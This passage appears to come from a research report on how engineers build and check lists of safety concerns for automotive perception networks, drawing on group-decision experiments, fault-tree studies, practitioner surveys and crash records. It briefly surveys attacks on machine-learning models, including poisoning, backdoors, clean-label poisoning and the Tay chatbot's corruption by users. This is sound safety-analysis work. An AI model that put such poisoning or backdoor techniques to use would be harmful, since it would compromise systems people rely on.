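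A study of newspapers suggests how strong such an effect might be. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die from each of 41 causes. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than death from diabetes. Combs and Slovic then counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts. The papers carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about death from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

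People's estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the newspapers. When the researchers held the true death rates constant, the correlations for the two newspapers were 0.89 and 0.85, so people and newspapers tended to err in the same direction. Slovic and colleagues caution that the cause is uncertain, since newspapers may also print what readers already find important. Similarly, engineers may worry about attacks because they read about them, or researchers may study attacks because engineers worry about them.

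The effect is not inevitable, since the first Bosch list includes labelling quality and the separation of test data despite citing almost no research on them. These problems are probably common knowledge among people who build perception networks. The experiments give more reason to worry about a problem that only one project, or one person on a project, has come across.

### Whether a second workshop would find the same concerns

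If two teams analyse the same system separately, the overlap between their results shows how much the results depend on the team. The simple model above can also predict this overlap. Suppose a department has 20 engineers who all know about adversarial examples. Each also knows about one problem that nobody else has noticed. The department holds two workshops and picks five people at random for each.

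The probability that both workshops list adversarial examples is 0.92², or 85 percent. A private problem gets onto a workshop's list only if the person who knows about it attends (probability 5/20) and mentions it (probability 0.4), so each has a 10 percent chance of being listed. On average, each workshop lists two of the 20 private problems, and the two lists have an average of 0.2 private problems in common.

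The two teams would agree about the well-known problem and disagree about almost all the unusual ones. In this model, they disagree only because different people attended, and the private problems could be just as dangerous as the well-known one. A manager who compared the two lists might miss this and conclude that only the agreed entry matters.

If everyone mentioned everything they knew, each workshop would list five private problems instead of two, but the lists would still share only 1.25 of them on average. Each list would miss the other 15 because the people who knew about them had not come. The choice of participants can therefore matter more than how they talk, especially for problems that arise outside the machine-learning team, such as in labelling or vehicle maintenance.

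Two researchers independently merged the labels for the EU AI Act list. Because both started from the same labels, comparing their results could show only whether people merge a given set of labels in the same way, not whether two teams would come up with the same labels.

None of the experiments above involved engineers listing the weaknesses of a neural network, but researchers could adapt the hidden-profile design fairly easily. They could plant a labelling fault in a dataset and give the evidence for it to only one engineer in each team of five, while all five receive the same report on adversarial examples. Some teams would talk from the start, and others would write down their concerns first. The researchers could then count how often teams mention the fault and how often they keep it in their final list. They would know the fault was real because they planted it, whereas people who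 make concern lists usually cannot know whether the problems they leave out are real.

### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

Engineers who receive a finished list have a different task, which is to notice what it leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a diagram of reasons why a car fails to start to test how well people do this. A fault tree divides a failure into branches, one for each type of cause. Theirs had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems.

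The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and to estimate how many belonged to each branch. One group saw the complete tree. Two groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility. If the students who saw the shortened trees had noticed what was missing, they would have put all the delays from the removed branches under "all other problems".

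When branches were removed from the tree, students moved only a small part of the missing delays to "all other problems." One shortened tree left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. According to Slovic and colleagues, the share for "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to roughly 16 percent. The students attributed most of the missing delays to the three branches they could still see, whose share of the total rose from 53 to about 84 percent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

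Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the study with car mechanics who had worked for an average of about 15 years, and the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a shortened tree, although they did not adjust fully either. Neither result supports the idea that an expert will reliably notice a gap.

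The experiments compared estimates from people who saw different trees, but nobody checked those estimates against repair records, so the results do not show which group was closer to the truth. People who saw the full tree may have overestimated some branches because it reminded them of rare causes. Still, the same failures cannot have two different distributions of causes, so at least some estimates must be wrong.

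Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, examined three possible reasons for the effect. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure whether an unlisted cause belongs under "other" or under one of the visible branches (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

Each explanation has different implications for a list of safety concerns. If availability is the problem, engineers need prompts from outside the list, such as accident reports. If ambiguity is the problem, the entries need clearer definitions. If credibility is the problem, the reputation that leads people to use a list from a respected company or standards committee could also make them stop looking for gaps in it.

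Adding an "other concerns" entry is therefore a weak safeguard. A team with 100 days for analysis may set aside five for problems not on the list, and that will feel like enough because nothing specific comes to mind. If the list omits labelling faults, the team is more likely to spend the other 95 days on brittleness and data coverage than to discover what is missing.

People are also too confident in such judgements. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Hynes and Vanmarcke in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. Because all seven were predicting the same embankment, this is weaker evidence than seven independent errors would be. It is still a good reason to ask for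 evidence when experts call a list comprehensive, as Sämann and colleagues called their five categories.

### Joining and splitting concerns

In the fault-tree experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered the same cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding more detail to the tree had only a small effect.

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers a formal explanation. It assumes that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If a person compares hypothesis A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

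P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support for each description. Now suppose that A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A broad description can have less support than its parts have combined when they are named separately, because naming a part reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have missed. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of an event equals the sum of the probabilities of the two non-overlapping parts that make it up, however they are described.

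This could affect a concern list. In an invented example, one team discusses what is most likely to cause the next serious failure of its network. It gives "brittleness" a support of 3 and all other causes together a support of 7, so it judges the probability of brittleness to be 30 percent. A second team splits brittleness into attacks, bad weather and sensor noise, with supports of 2, 2 and 1.5. These add up to 5.5, and with the other causes still at 7, the judged probability of brittleness becomes 5.5 / 12.5, or 44 percent. The second team could easily assign more people to brittleness than the first, even though both have the same evidence.

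How an editor divides topics can therefore influence priorities. The Bosch revision split one entry on development data into four, and the split alone may have made data problems seem more serious. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the single entry could have made them seem too minor. Neither the fault-tree experiments nor support theory can determine the right number of entries, since people's judgements can be too high after a split or too low after a merger. Slovic and colleagues report that people generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so giving a rare concern its own entry could exaggerate it further.

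Merging also causes a problem when one part of the merged entry is much better known than the others. "Brittleness" covers attacks, fog and sensor noise, but an engineer who has just read several papers on adversarial examples may think mostly of attacks and overlook the rest. Something similar happened to the robustness entry that Pavlitska and colleagues adopted.

This complicates comparing expert lists with literature surveys. An expert list that puts adversarial examples under brittleness seems to give them less weight than a survey that lists them separately. Support theory suggests that merging the two should reduce their combined weight, but the merger could also increase the share of the group's attention that goes to adversarial examples. One would have to see how teams divide their time within the merged entry to know which effect is larger.

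Listing the parts under the heading is an easy way to limit the damage. An entry could read "brittleness, including fog, sensor noise and deliberate attacks", with a separate question for each. The team could still treat related weaknesses together, and nobody would have to remember what the heading covers. But the list is itself a small fault tree, and people may overlook whatever it omits.

### Procedures that might help

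Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people first develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. This removes production blocking while people are generating ideas, which is when it does the most harm. It would probably also help people share what only they know, because the engineer who knows about the labelling fault would write it down before hearing four colleagues talk about attacks.

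Other experiments they describe support parts of this advice. Street found that groups of three had more ideas when members wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a colleague. In an experiment by Bouchard, groups did better when members spoke in a fixed order and had to say "pass" if they had nothing to add. Harkins and Petty asked people to think of uses for an object, and those who believed each member of their group had a different object produced more ideas than those who believed everyone had the same one. A workshop could apply this by asking one engineer to concentrate on labels, another on sensors and a third on test data.

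The nominal group technique combines several of these steps. Participants write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and then vote privately. This differs from the nominal groups in the experiments, whose members never met. Electronic brainstorming, in which people type their ideas into a shared system, also avoids waiting to speak. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* mentions it as a way to stimulate idea generation.

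However, Stroebe and Diehl later reviewed attempts to overcome production blocking and concluded that even the most successful had only raised group members to the level they would have reached by working alone. They attribute the continued popularity of group discussion partly to an "illusion of group effectivity", the belief that talking together is a good way to generate ideas. If they are right, a company can't reliably judge a workshop by how productive its participants felt.

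Experts still need to meet to decide what to merge or drop, and the main danger in these meetings is agreeing too early. One remedy is to assign someone to argue against the group's preferred option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment on team decisions, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out, and similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared free discussion with another advocacy procedure. The advocacy groups discussed more of both the information that everyone had and the information that only one member had.

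Before a team merges two entries in a concern list, the advocate could be asked to describe a failure that engineers would probably find with separate entries but miss with a single one. If nobody can think of such a failure, the merger is probably harmless. But the advocate depends on the same limited knowledge as everyone else, so this works better for entries people have already proposed than for problems nobody in the room knows about.

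In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously instead of meeting. A coordinator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they can revise their own over several rounds. They don't have to wait to speak, and they cannot see whether a senior colleague disagrees with them. The main objection is that experts may move towards the majority view only because it is the majority view.

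The labelling example shows how this could happen. Suppose the five engineers rate the seriousness of the labelling fault from 1 to 5. The four who know nothing about it each give it a 2, and the engineer who found it gives it a 5. The coordinator reports a median of 2. In the second round, the four see no reason to change, while the fifth wonders whether she exaggerated and moves to 3. The range of ratings has shrunk from three points to one, so the coordinator could report that the experts are approaching consensus. But the average has fallen from 2.6 to 2.2, further from the 5 first given by the only engineer with evidence.

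Similarly, Stasser and Titus found that face-to-face discussion increased support for the candidate who already had the most. Anonymity removes some of the social pressure behind such shifts, but a purely numerical summary still shows people where the majority stands and leaves out what only one member saw.

The coordinator can change this by circulating reasons along with the ratings. If the second questionnaire includes the sentence from the labelling guideline and a photograph of a half-hidden pedestrian without a label, the other four experts have evidence to judge. They might raise their ratings to 4, or one of them might point out that a later guideline has already fixed the problem. In either case, ratings would change because of evidence about the network, which would make agreement in the next round more informative.

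## What practitioners and records of real failures name

Engineers may agree only because they have read the same papers. It therefore helps to ask people who rarely read those papers, and to look at what has gone wrong in practice. Both kinds of evidence have gaps. People cannot report an attack they never looked for, and accident investigators may establish that a car misjudged an object without finding out why.

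### Which attacks companies fear most

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about how they protect their machine-learning systems. They spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though in some organisations one person held both roles. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which would harm the organisation most.

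| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private training data from a model | 4 |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger in a model | 4 |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input | 2 |
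| Adversarial examples in the physical world | Alters an object, such as a road sign | 0 |

Nobody chose any of the other four. Each organisation could choose only one answer, but the answers add up to 29. The table of industries also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one organisation twice.

Adversarial examples dominate the research on attacks, yet only two organisations put them first. This seems to be good evidence that researchers and companies have different priorities, but it is weak evidence about cars. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, and the rest included hospitals, banks and government bodies. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that attacks on physical objects ranked low because the organisations had no products such as cars or drones. A bank, for example, has more reason to worry about leaked customer data.

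Publicity may have influenced the ranking too. The team thinks that companies worry about poisoning partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it hostile messages, and within a day it was posting its own. One financial technology company said it feared an "attack on Tay" that would make its own system recommend unsuitable products. Practitioners may read fewer papers than researchers, but they read the news, and one notorious case can affect their judgement, much as newspaper reports seem to affect people's estimates of causes of death.

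The interviews also cannot show whether attacks matter more than other problems, because the team asked only about failures caused by an attacker. It deliberately left out distribution shift, ordinary image corruption and naturally occurring adversarial examples, and it did not offer labelling errors as an option. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so many of the others were ranking threats they had just heard described.

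### What people mention without a list

A better way to find out what worries people is to ask before giving them any options. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) began by asking 139 practitioners about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. Two researchers then sorted the answers by topic, and one answer could cover several.

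The largest group, with 52 mentions, was about data problems such as leaks or the difficulty of sharing sensitive records. Conventional computer security came next with 35. Attacks on machine learning had 21, including seven about poisoning and three about evasion, which is security researchers' term for adversarial examples. Ten mentions were about machine-learning problems that involve no attacker, such as models that nobody can explain or data that change over time. That number would probably have been much higher if the question had been about safety instead of security.

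Grosse and colleagues then described several attacks in two sentences each, without naming them, and asked how relevant each one was. They included a nonsensical attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. People rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Ratings in such surveys may therefore partly reflect a general willingness to take seriously any threat a researcher describes.

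People who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that no outsider could reach the data, that the attack made no sense in their application, or that nobody would have a motive. Six of those who took it seriously said it was not really a security issue, and one thought it might be "a case of overfitting". This is a sensible answer for a safety engineer, who has to deal with brittleness whether or not there is an attacker.

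The team also asked whether anyone had ever circumvented the participants' AI systems. Of the 24 people who said yes, only five described attacks on machine learning, while six described data breaches, four described other security incidents such as stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

Two of the five cases involve autonomous vehicles. Both participants reported image recognition errors that led to dangerous path planning, and both doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In a third case, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation, so they delayed or sabotaged the labelling. Grosse and colleagues count this as poisoning, but an engineer with a concern list would look for it under labelling quality. The remedy there is to check a sample of labels, which would work against both careless and hostile workers.

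### Whether knowledge creates the concern

The 40 participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated the real attacks as more relevant than the other participants did. Having already experienced an incident made no measurable difference to these ratings. Grosse and colleagues say they cannot tell whether knowledge came first, as it may make people worry, or worry did, as it may lead people to read up on the subject.

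If people have to know about an attack before they worry about it, a low rating could reflect ignorance, as in the SMILE survey. But high concern can also partly reflect research attention, because the people who know most about attacks have mostly learned about them from the literature.

The sample probably leans towards people already interested in the topic. Grosse and colleagues recruited some participants from online communities, including one devoted to a toolbox for testing models against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their field. Including them would probably have lowered the average level of concern.

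In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report that a background in security is associated with concern about attacks, whereas a background in machine learning is not. This would matter for choosing workshop participants, but the evidence is weak. They surveyed 12 professionals, recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. The p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work, compared with 0.101 and 0.056 for machine learning education and work. A common correction for the six tests they ran would require a p-value below about 0.008, which neither security result meets. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people for comparison.

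Of the eight survey participants asked about types of neural network, only one had used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic data, but four saw security problems in them. At least three of those four had therefore never worked with these networks, so their answers may be right but are not independent observations from practice.

### Who could reach the network

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what an attacker would be able to do, rather than what they fear. The team asked who has access to their training data, their model, and its inputs and outputs, then compared the answers with the access that researchers assume attackers have in published work.

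Many papers on adversarial examples assume that the attacker can see the network's internal parameters and also choose its inputs. Only 4.1 percent of the participants gave outsiders both kinds of access, while 34.6 percent let outsiders choose inputs, with or without access to the parameters. These percentages are of the whole sample, including people who skipped the questions, so the real shares could be somewhat higher.

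The team also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that participants allow. Most of the published attacks it considered need between 100 and 1,000 queries to a model whose parameters are hidden. Only 4.8 percent of participants reported a limit in that range. About 16 percent allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many allowed an unlimited number. Researchers had concentrated on a situation that few companies are in, although companies that allow unlimited queries are also exposed to these attacks.

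About 25 of the participants (9.2 percent) worked for car makers or suppliers, and Grosse and colleagues do not report their answers separately. The questions also suit a web service better than a car. A car maker can truthfully say that outsiders cannot submit images to its network, but anybody can put a sticker where the camera will see it. Someone who buys the car can also test stickers in private as often as necessary before putting one on a public sign. The 34.6 percent is therefore probably too low for physical attacks on vehicles, but 4.1 percent may be a fair estimate for attacks that require the network's parameters.

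Fear and publicity affect the answers to this survey less than those to the others, because people usually know who can use their system. Participants' knowledge of AI security made no significant difference to the access they reported. But Grosse and colleagues warn that the answers cover only the routes that practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be greater. They also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to detect an attack, but discarded the question because the answers, which clustered around 50, seemed to contain too little information. If practitioners can only guess whether they would notice an attack, their reports of never having seen one are weak evidence that none occurred.

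### Interviews about hazards

None of these surveys asked about safety. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) did so in general terms in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewing eight people about how teams look for hazards in AI systems. The interviewees included a safety lead at a large autonomous-vehicle company, a research scientist, consultants and a professor who teaches software engineering for AI.

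The team approached 37 people, many of them personal contacts, and expected more of them to agree. It suspects that the subject put people off, because a company that admits knowing about a risk may later be liable for it. Two interviewees asked to see the questions in advance so that they could get approval to speak. Some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards, to avoid being blamed for those they found. Interviews may therefore miss problems with perception networks that engineers at these companies know about.

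The interviewees talked mostly about how the work gets done. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which made it hard to trace a hazard as the system changed. A participant who had brought a new method into a company found that people liked it but could not finish it in the time they had. Others said hazard analysis has to start again almost as soon as it ends, because the software has changed.

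Two of the practitioners' stories are about people being left out of safety discussions. One team excluded a designer from its hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that other engineers kept details from the safety team because they thought it wasn't technical enough. Changing the order of speaking would not fix either problem, because the designer was absent and the safety team lacked the details, whereas people in the group experiments had information that they failed to mention. As a countermeasure, one company invited employees to submit written reports of possible hazards and paid a bonus if the failure later occurred.

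For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former railway workers in Britain to learn how they understand safety and whether they think technology from cars would work on trains. They recruited the participants, who included drivers, route designers and union safety staff, through ASLEF, the train drivers' union. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes.

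The participants stressed how much a train driver knows before seeing anything. Two explained that a car driver reacts to signals as they appear, whereas a train driver has to know the position of signals, level crossings and speed limits kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks and sometimes months. They also raised matters that an engineer would not discover by studying a camera, such as embankments more than a century old, the temperature in the cab and the long intervals between toilet breaks. Several liked the idea of displays that help drivers read signals, but they did not think the railway was ready to do without drivers.

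Nobody in the published account of these interviews named adversarial examples or labelling errors as a danger, but that means little because Hunter and colleagues did not ask how neural networks fail. Choosing a drivers' union may also have made scepticism about driverless trains more likely. The interviews are more useful for adding detail to a concern already on a list than for adding a new one. Interviewers asked some participants about the strangest object they had seen or heard of on the track. A driver with 50 years' experience can probably name things that no dataset contains, and a team working on the concern about rare cases could turn each answer into a test image.

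### Faults that only interviews revealed

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova et al., 2019) classifies what goes wrong when people build neural networks. Humbatova and colleagues analysed 1,059 items from GitHub, where developers share code and discuss its defects, and Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their taxonomy has five main categories and 92 types of fault, according to the summary in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024).

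The two kinds of source produced quite different results. The table lists the five faults that came up most often online, with the number of mentions in each source.

| Fault | GitHub and Stack Overflow | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape (an array of numbers with the wrong dimensions) | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong shape of input data for a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Missing preprocessing of the data | 11 | 22 |
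| Wrong use of a programming interface | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong shape of input data for a method | 6 | 0 |

In the online sources alone, wrongly shaped arrays rank as the main problem and missing preprocessing ranks third. Including the interviews moves missing preprocessing to first. A likely reason is that an array of the wrong shape usually stops the program with an error message, which a developer can paste into a question, while a network trained on badly prepared images may run and give worse answers without producing an error message.

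The entire category of training-process faults came only from the interviews. Humbatova and colleagues had expected this, because developers usually can't solve such problems by posting a question online. The category for programming interfaces came only from the online sources. They conclude that leaving out either source would have made the taxonomy incomplete. In their follow-up survey of 21 other developers, at least half had experienced 13 of the 15 fault categories. This confirms that the categories are real, but like the SMILE survey, it is a weak test of whether any are missing.

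The training category is especially relevant to the Bosch lists. The first list, finished a few months after this taxonomy appeared, had no entry on how engineers train a network, and the 2024 revision added one. The new entry matches the category only loosely, because Abrecht and colleagues leave out general training problems covered in textbooks, such as overfitting, and concentrate on choices that affect safety, such as the loss function. Even so, 20 interviews about everyday mistakes had already turned up training problems, an area the four specialists who wrote the first list omitted.

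The taxonomy has its own bias because it covers mistakes that developers noticed, and its online part comes from projects that use three popular programming frameworks. Car makers do not post their perception code on GitHub, so the online part leaves it out. A developer who lacks images of rare road users would also not consider that a fault, because nothing in the code needs correcting.

### Matching real failures to the fourteen concerns

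If the Bosch list is complete within its limits, an engineer should be able to assign any failure of a perception network to at least one of its fourteen concerns. The best-documented case for testing this is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the self-driving car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was moving into the car's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Once the system recognised the emergency, it delayed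 hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator, who should have intervened, was looking at her phone.

The table splits this crash into its parts and adds failures from the surveys and interviews.

| Failure | Closest of the fourteen concerns | What falls outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: the classification kept changing | Brittleness, or insufficient coverage of the domain | |
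| Tempe: no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | |
| Tempe: earlier positions discarded, braking delayed | None | Tracking and planning |
| Tempe: the operator was not watching the road | None | Human supervision |
| A car's vision system does not distinguish a truck from the sky | Coverage, brittleness or rare cases | |
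| Image-recognition errors lead to dangerous path planning | Impossible to tell | Possibly planning |
| Workers sabotage the labelling | Insufficient labelling quality | The workers' motive |
| Missing preprocessing | Domain mismatch, if the car prepares images differently from the training data | Otherwise a programming fault |
| Wrong tensor shape | None | Programming fault |
| A train derails on debris from an old earthwork | None | Infrastructure |

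The truck case comes from Martelaro and colleagues, who mention fatal crashes of this kind. The derailment happened near Stonehaven, Scotland, in 2020. Hunter and colleagues' interviewees cited it as an example of a danger that nobody in the cab could have dealt with. A drain intended to prevent it had not been designed to the required standard.

Most of the failures without a matching concern are outside the list's intended scope. Abrecht and colleagues restrict it to perception and to systems that are otherwise free of faults, which excludes the wrong tensor shape and the braking delay. They also assume that people use the system as intended, which rules out a test operator looking at a phone. It would be unfair to call these failures gaps in the list, but a company still has to deal with them and will need other lists to do so.

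A list limited to perception can also easily hide how the parts of the Tempe crash interacted. Abrecht and colleagues note that unstable predictions cause difficulties for a tracker, the software that follows an object over time. An engineer working through their entry on brittleness would therefore ask how often the classification changes. But the danger depended equally on what the tracker did after each change, and the same unstable classification might have been harmless if the tracker had kept the object's earlier positions.

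In the Microsoft interviews, more organisations chose poisoning than any other attack. The Siemens list has an entry for it, but none of the fourteen Bosch headings mentions it. Bosch's entry on labelling would cover wrong labels, including those from saboteurs, but not what Kakkad and colleagues describe as clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds harmless-looking examples with correct labels so that the network later misclassifies a chosen input.

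The SOTIF standard's exclusion of deliberate attacks doesn't fully explain why poisoning is omitted, because Abrecht and colleagues discuss adversarial patches. A better defence is that poisoning requires an attacker, while a brittle model can fail without one. Even so, a team that sees adversarial examples on its safety list might assume the list covers attacks in general. A note in the entry on data referring engineers to the security team would prevent that misunderstanding.

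### Why failure records rarely reveal a concern

Abrecht and colleagues define a concern by its underlying cause, but investigators mostly see outputs. The Tempe record lists how the software classified Herzberg from moment to moment, but it does not establish why the classification changed. The training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles, which would belong under coverage, or the network may have reacted strongly to small changes between one sensor reading and the next, which would belong under brittleness. These problems would need different repairs. The case of the truck that looked like sky has even more possible explanations.

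This uncertainty probably favours well-known concerns. Someone who has read a lot about brittleness will tend to attribute an unexplained error to it. Labelling faults are especially likely to be overlooked, because finding them means going back to the training images and checking boxes that people drew years earlier. Two people could reduce this effect by coding each failure separately and recording every concern that fits. For the image-recognition errors in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, they would have to record nearly all fourteen concerns.

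Some dangerous weaknesses will not have caused a recorded failure at all. Suppose that a weakness causes λ serious errors per kilometre, that a fleet drives d kilometres, and that investigators trace a share r of those errors to their cause. If the errors occur independently, the number of traced cases follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is

P(no record) = e^(−λdr)

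While a fleet is small, the absence of recorded failures proves little. In an invented example, a labelling fault leads to one serious error every 50 million kilometres, and investigators find the true cause a quarter of the time. After the fleet has driven 20 million kilometres, the expected number of errors traced to the fault is 0.1, and the probability of having no record of one is about 90 percent. After a billion kilometres, the expected number would be five, and the probability of no record would be below 1 percent.

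Attacks are even harder to find this way. An attacker can remove a sticker after the crash, and the data will then show only an ordinary-looking misclassification. The two vehicle cases in the 2022 survey were probably accidental, as the people who reported them thought, but neither they nor the researchers could rule out an attack. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but an attacker who finds a working method may use it on many cars in one week.

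A record of past failures also cannot include problems that did not exist when it was compiled. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which designers of earlier datasets had not foreseen. A detector trained on such data would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians, although the riders move much faster. No accident report could have mentioned scooters before they appeared on the streets, but engineers could still have listed the general concern that the world changes after training, as the first Bosch list did.

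## Estimating and reducing what a list has missed

Comparing two separately made lists of safety concerns can give a rough idea of how many problems both have missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. It has had some success with software defects and literature searches, but lists of safety concerns fit most of its assumptions poorly.

### From fish to concerns

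A biologist catches n₁ fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Once they have mixed with the others, she catches n₂ fish and finds marks on m of them. If marked fish are as common in her second catch as in the whole lake, which holds N fish, then

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

A large overlap suggests that she has already caught most of the fish, while a small one suggests that the lake holds many more.

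Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the idea to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into the Limfjord in Denmark. They apply it to literature searches. In one medical review, one author found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, with 171 in common. Together the two found 271, and the method suggests they missed about four.

The same calculation works for the ten challenges from Adler and colleagues and the seven categories from Borg and colleagues, but someone first has to decide which entries match.

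| Entry among the ten | Entry among the seven | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness against adversarial attacks | Adversarial attacks | Match | Match |
| Interpretability | Transparency | Match | Match |
| Verification and validation | Test specification | Match | Match |
| Noisy real-world data | Robustness | No match | Match |
| Development process for networks | Systems engineering | No match | Match |

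Under the loose rule, five entries match and the estimated total is 10 × 7 / 5 = 14. The two lists contain 12 different entries between them, so two are missing. Under the strict rule, only three match, which raises the estimated total to about 23. The lists then contain 14 different entries, so about nine are missing. The difference depends entirely on whether an editor counts, for example, noisy data and robustness as one problem.

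Webster and Kemp also give a formula for the average number of missing items, X, and its standard deviation, σ, when both searchers try to find everything:

X = (n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1) / m

σ² = (n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1)(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / [m²(m − 1)]

Their X is larger than the simple estimate because it averages over all possible totals, including some very large ones.

| Matching entries | Different entries found | Missing, by the simple formula | Missing, by Webster and Kemp's formula | Standard deviation |
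|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 27.0 | 34.5 |

With lists this short, the uncertainty is about as large as the estimate. Three matches could occur when almost nothing is missing or when 25 concerns are. A safety engineer can use the formula to show that a claim of completeness has little support, but not to determine how many concerns are missing.

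Estimates from longer lists depend less on the matching rule. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, compared two public collections of causes and effects, one with 12,741 entries and the other with 5,316. Only 208 entries appeared in both with identical wording, which gives an estimated total of about 326,000. When they used a language-processing tool to merge entries with nearly the same meaning, the estimate fell 10 percent to about 294,000, which is within the margin of error of the first estimate.

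Berenberg and Bagrow's way of choosing the matching rule could also help with concern lists. They loosened the rule step by step and stopped when causes began to merge with their own effects. For example, if a collection says that a virus causes sickness, "virus" and "sickness" should stay separate entries. Engineers could similarly write down a few pairs of concerns that must stay separate, such as the two kinds of distribution shift in the revised Bosch list, and reject any rule that merges a pair. They should do this before they calculate the total, because otherwise they could choose the rule that makes their list look complete.

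Broad headings can make almost any list look complete. If two teams each sort every concern they know of under "data", "model" and "evaluation", all three headings match, so the estimated total is three and the estimated number missing is zero.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that whether one searcher finds an item does not affect the other's chance of finding it. Lists of safety concerns often violate this assumption. All nine concerns on the first Bosch list have at least a rough counterpart among the 24 Siemens entries, so the estimated total is 9 × 24 / 9 = 24, which would mean that no concerns are missing. But the overlap is complete because Siemens started from the Bosch list, so it is not evidence about what both companies overlooked.

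Shared reading has a weaker form of the same effect. Suppose there are 20 concerns, and two teams list ten and seven of them. Independent teams would have 3.5 entries in common on average, which gives the correct estimate of 20. If both teams have read the same papers and share five entries, the estimate falls to 14. Their lists together contain 12 concerns, so they would believe they had missed two when they had missed eight.

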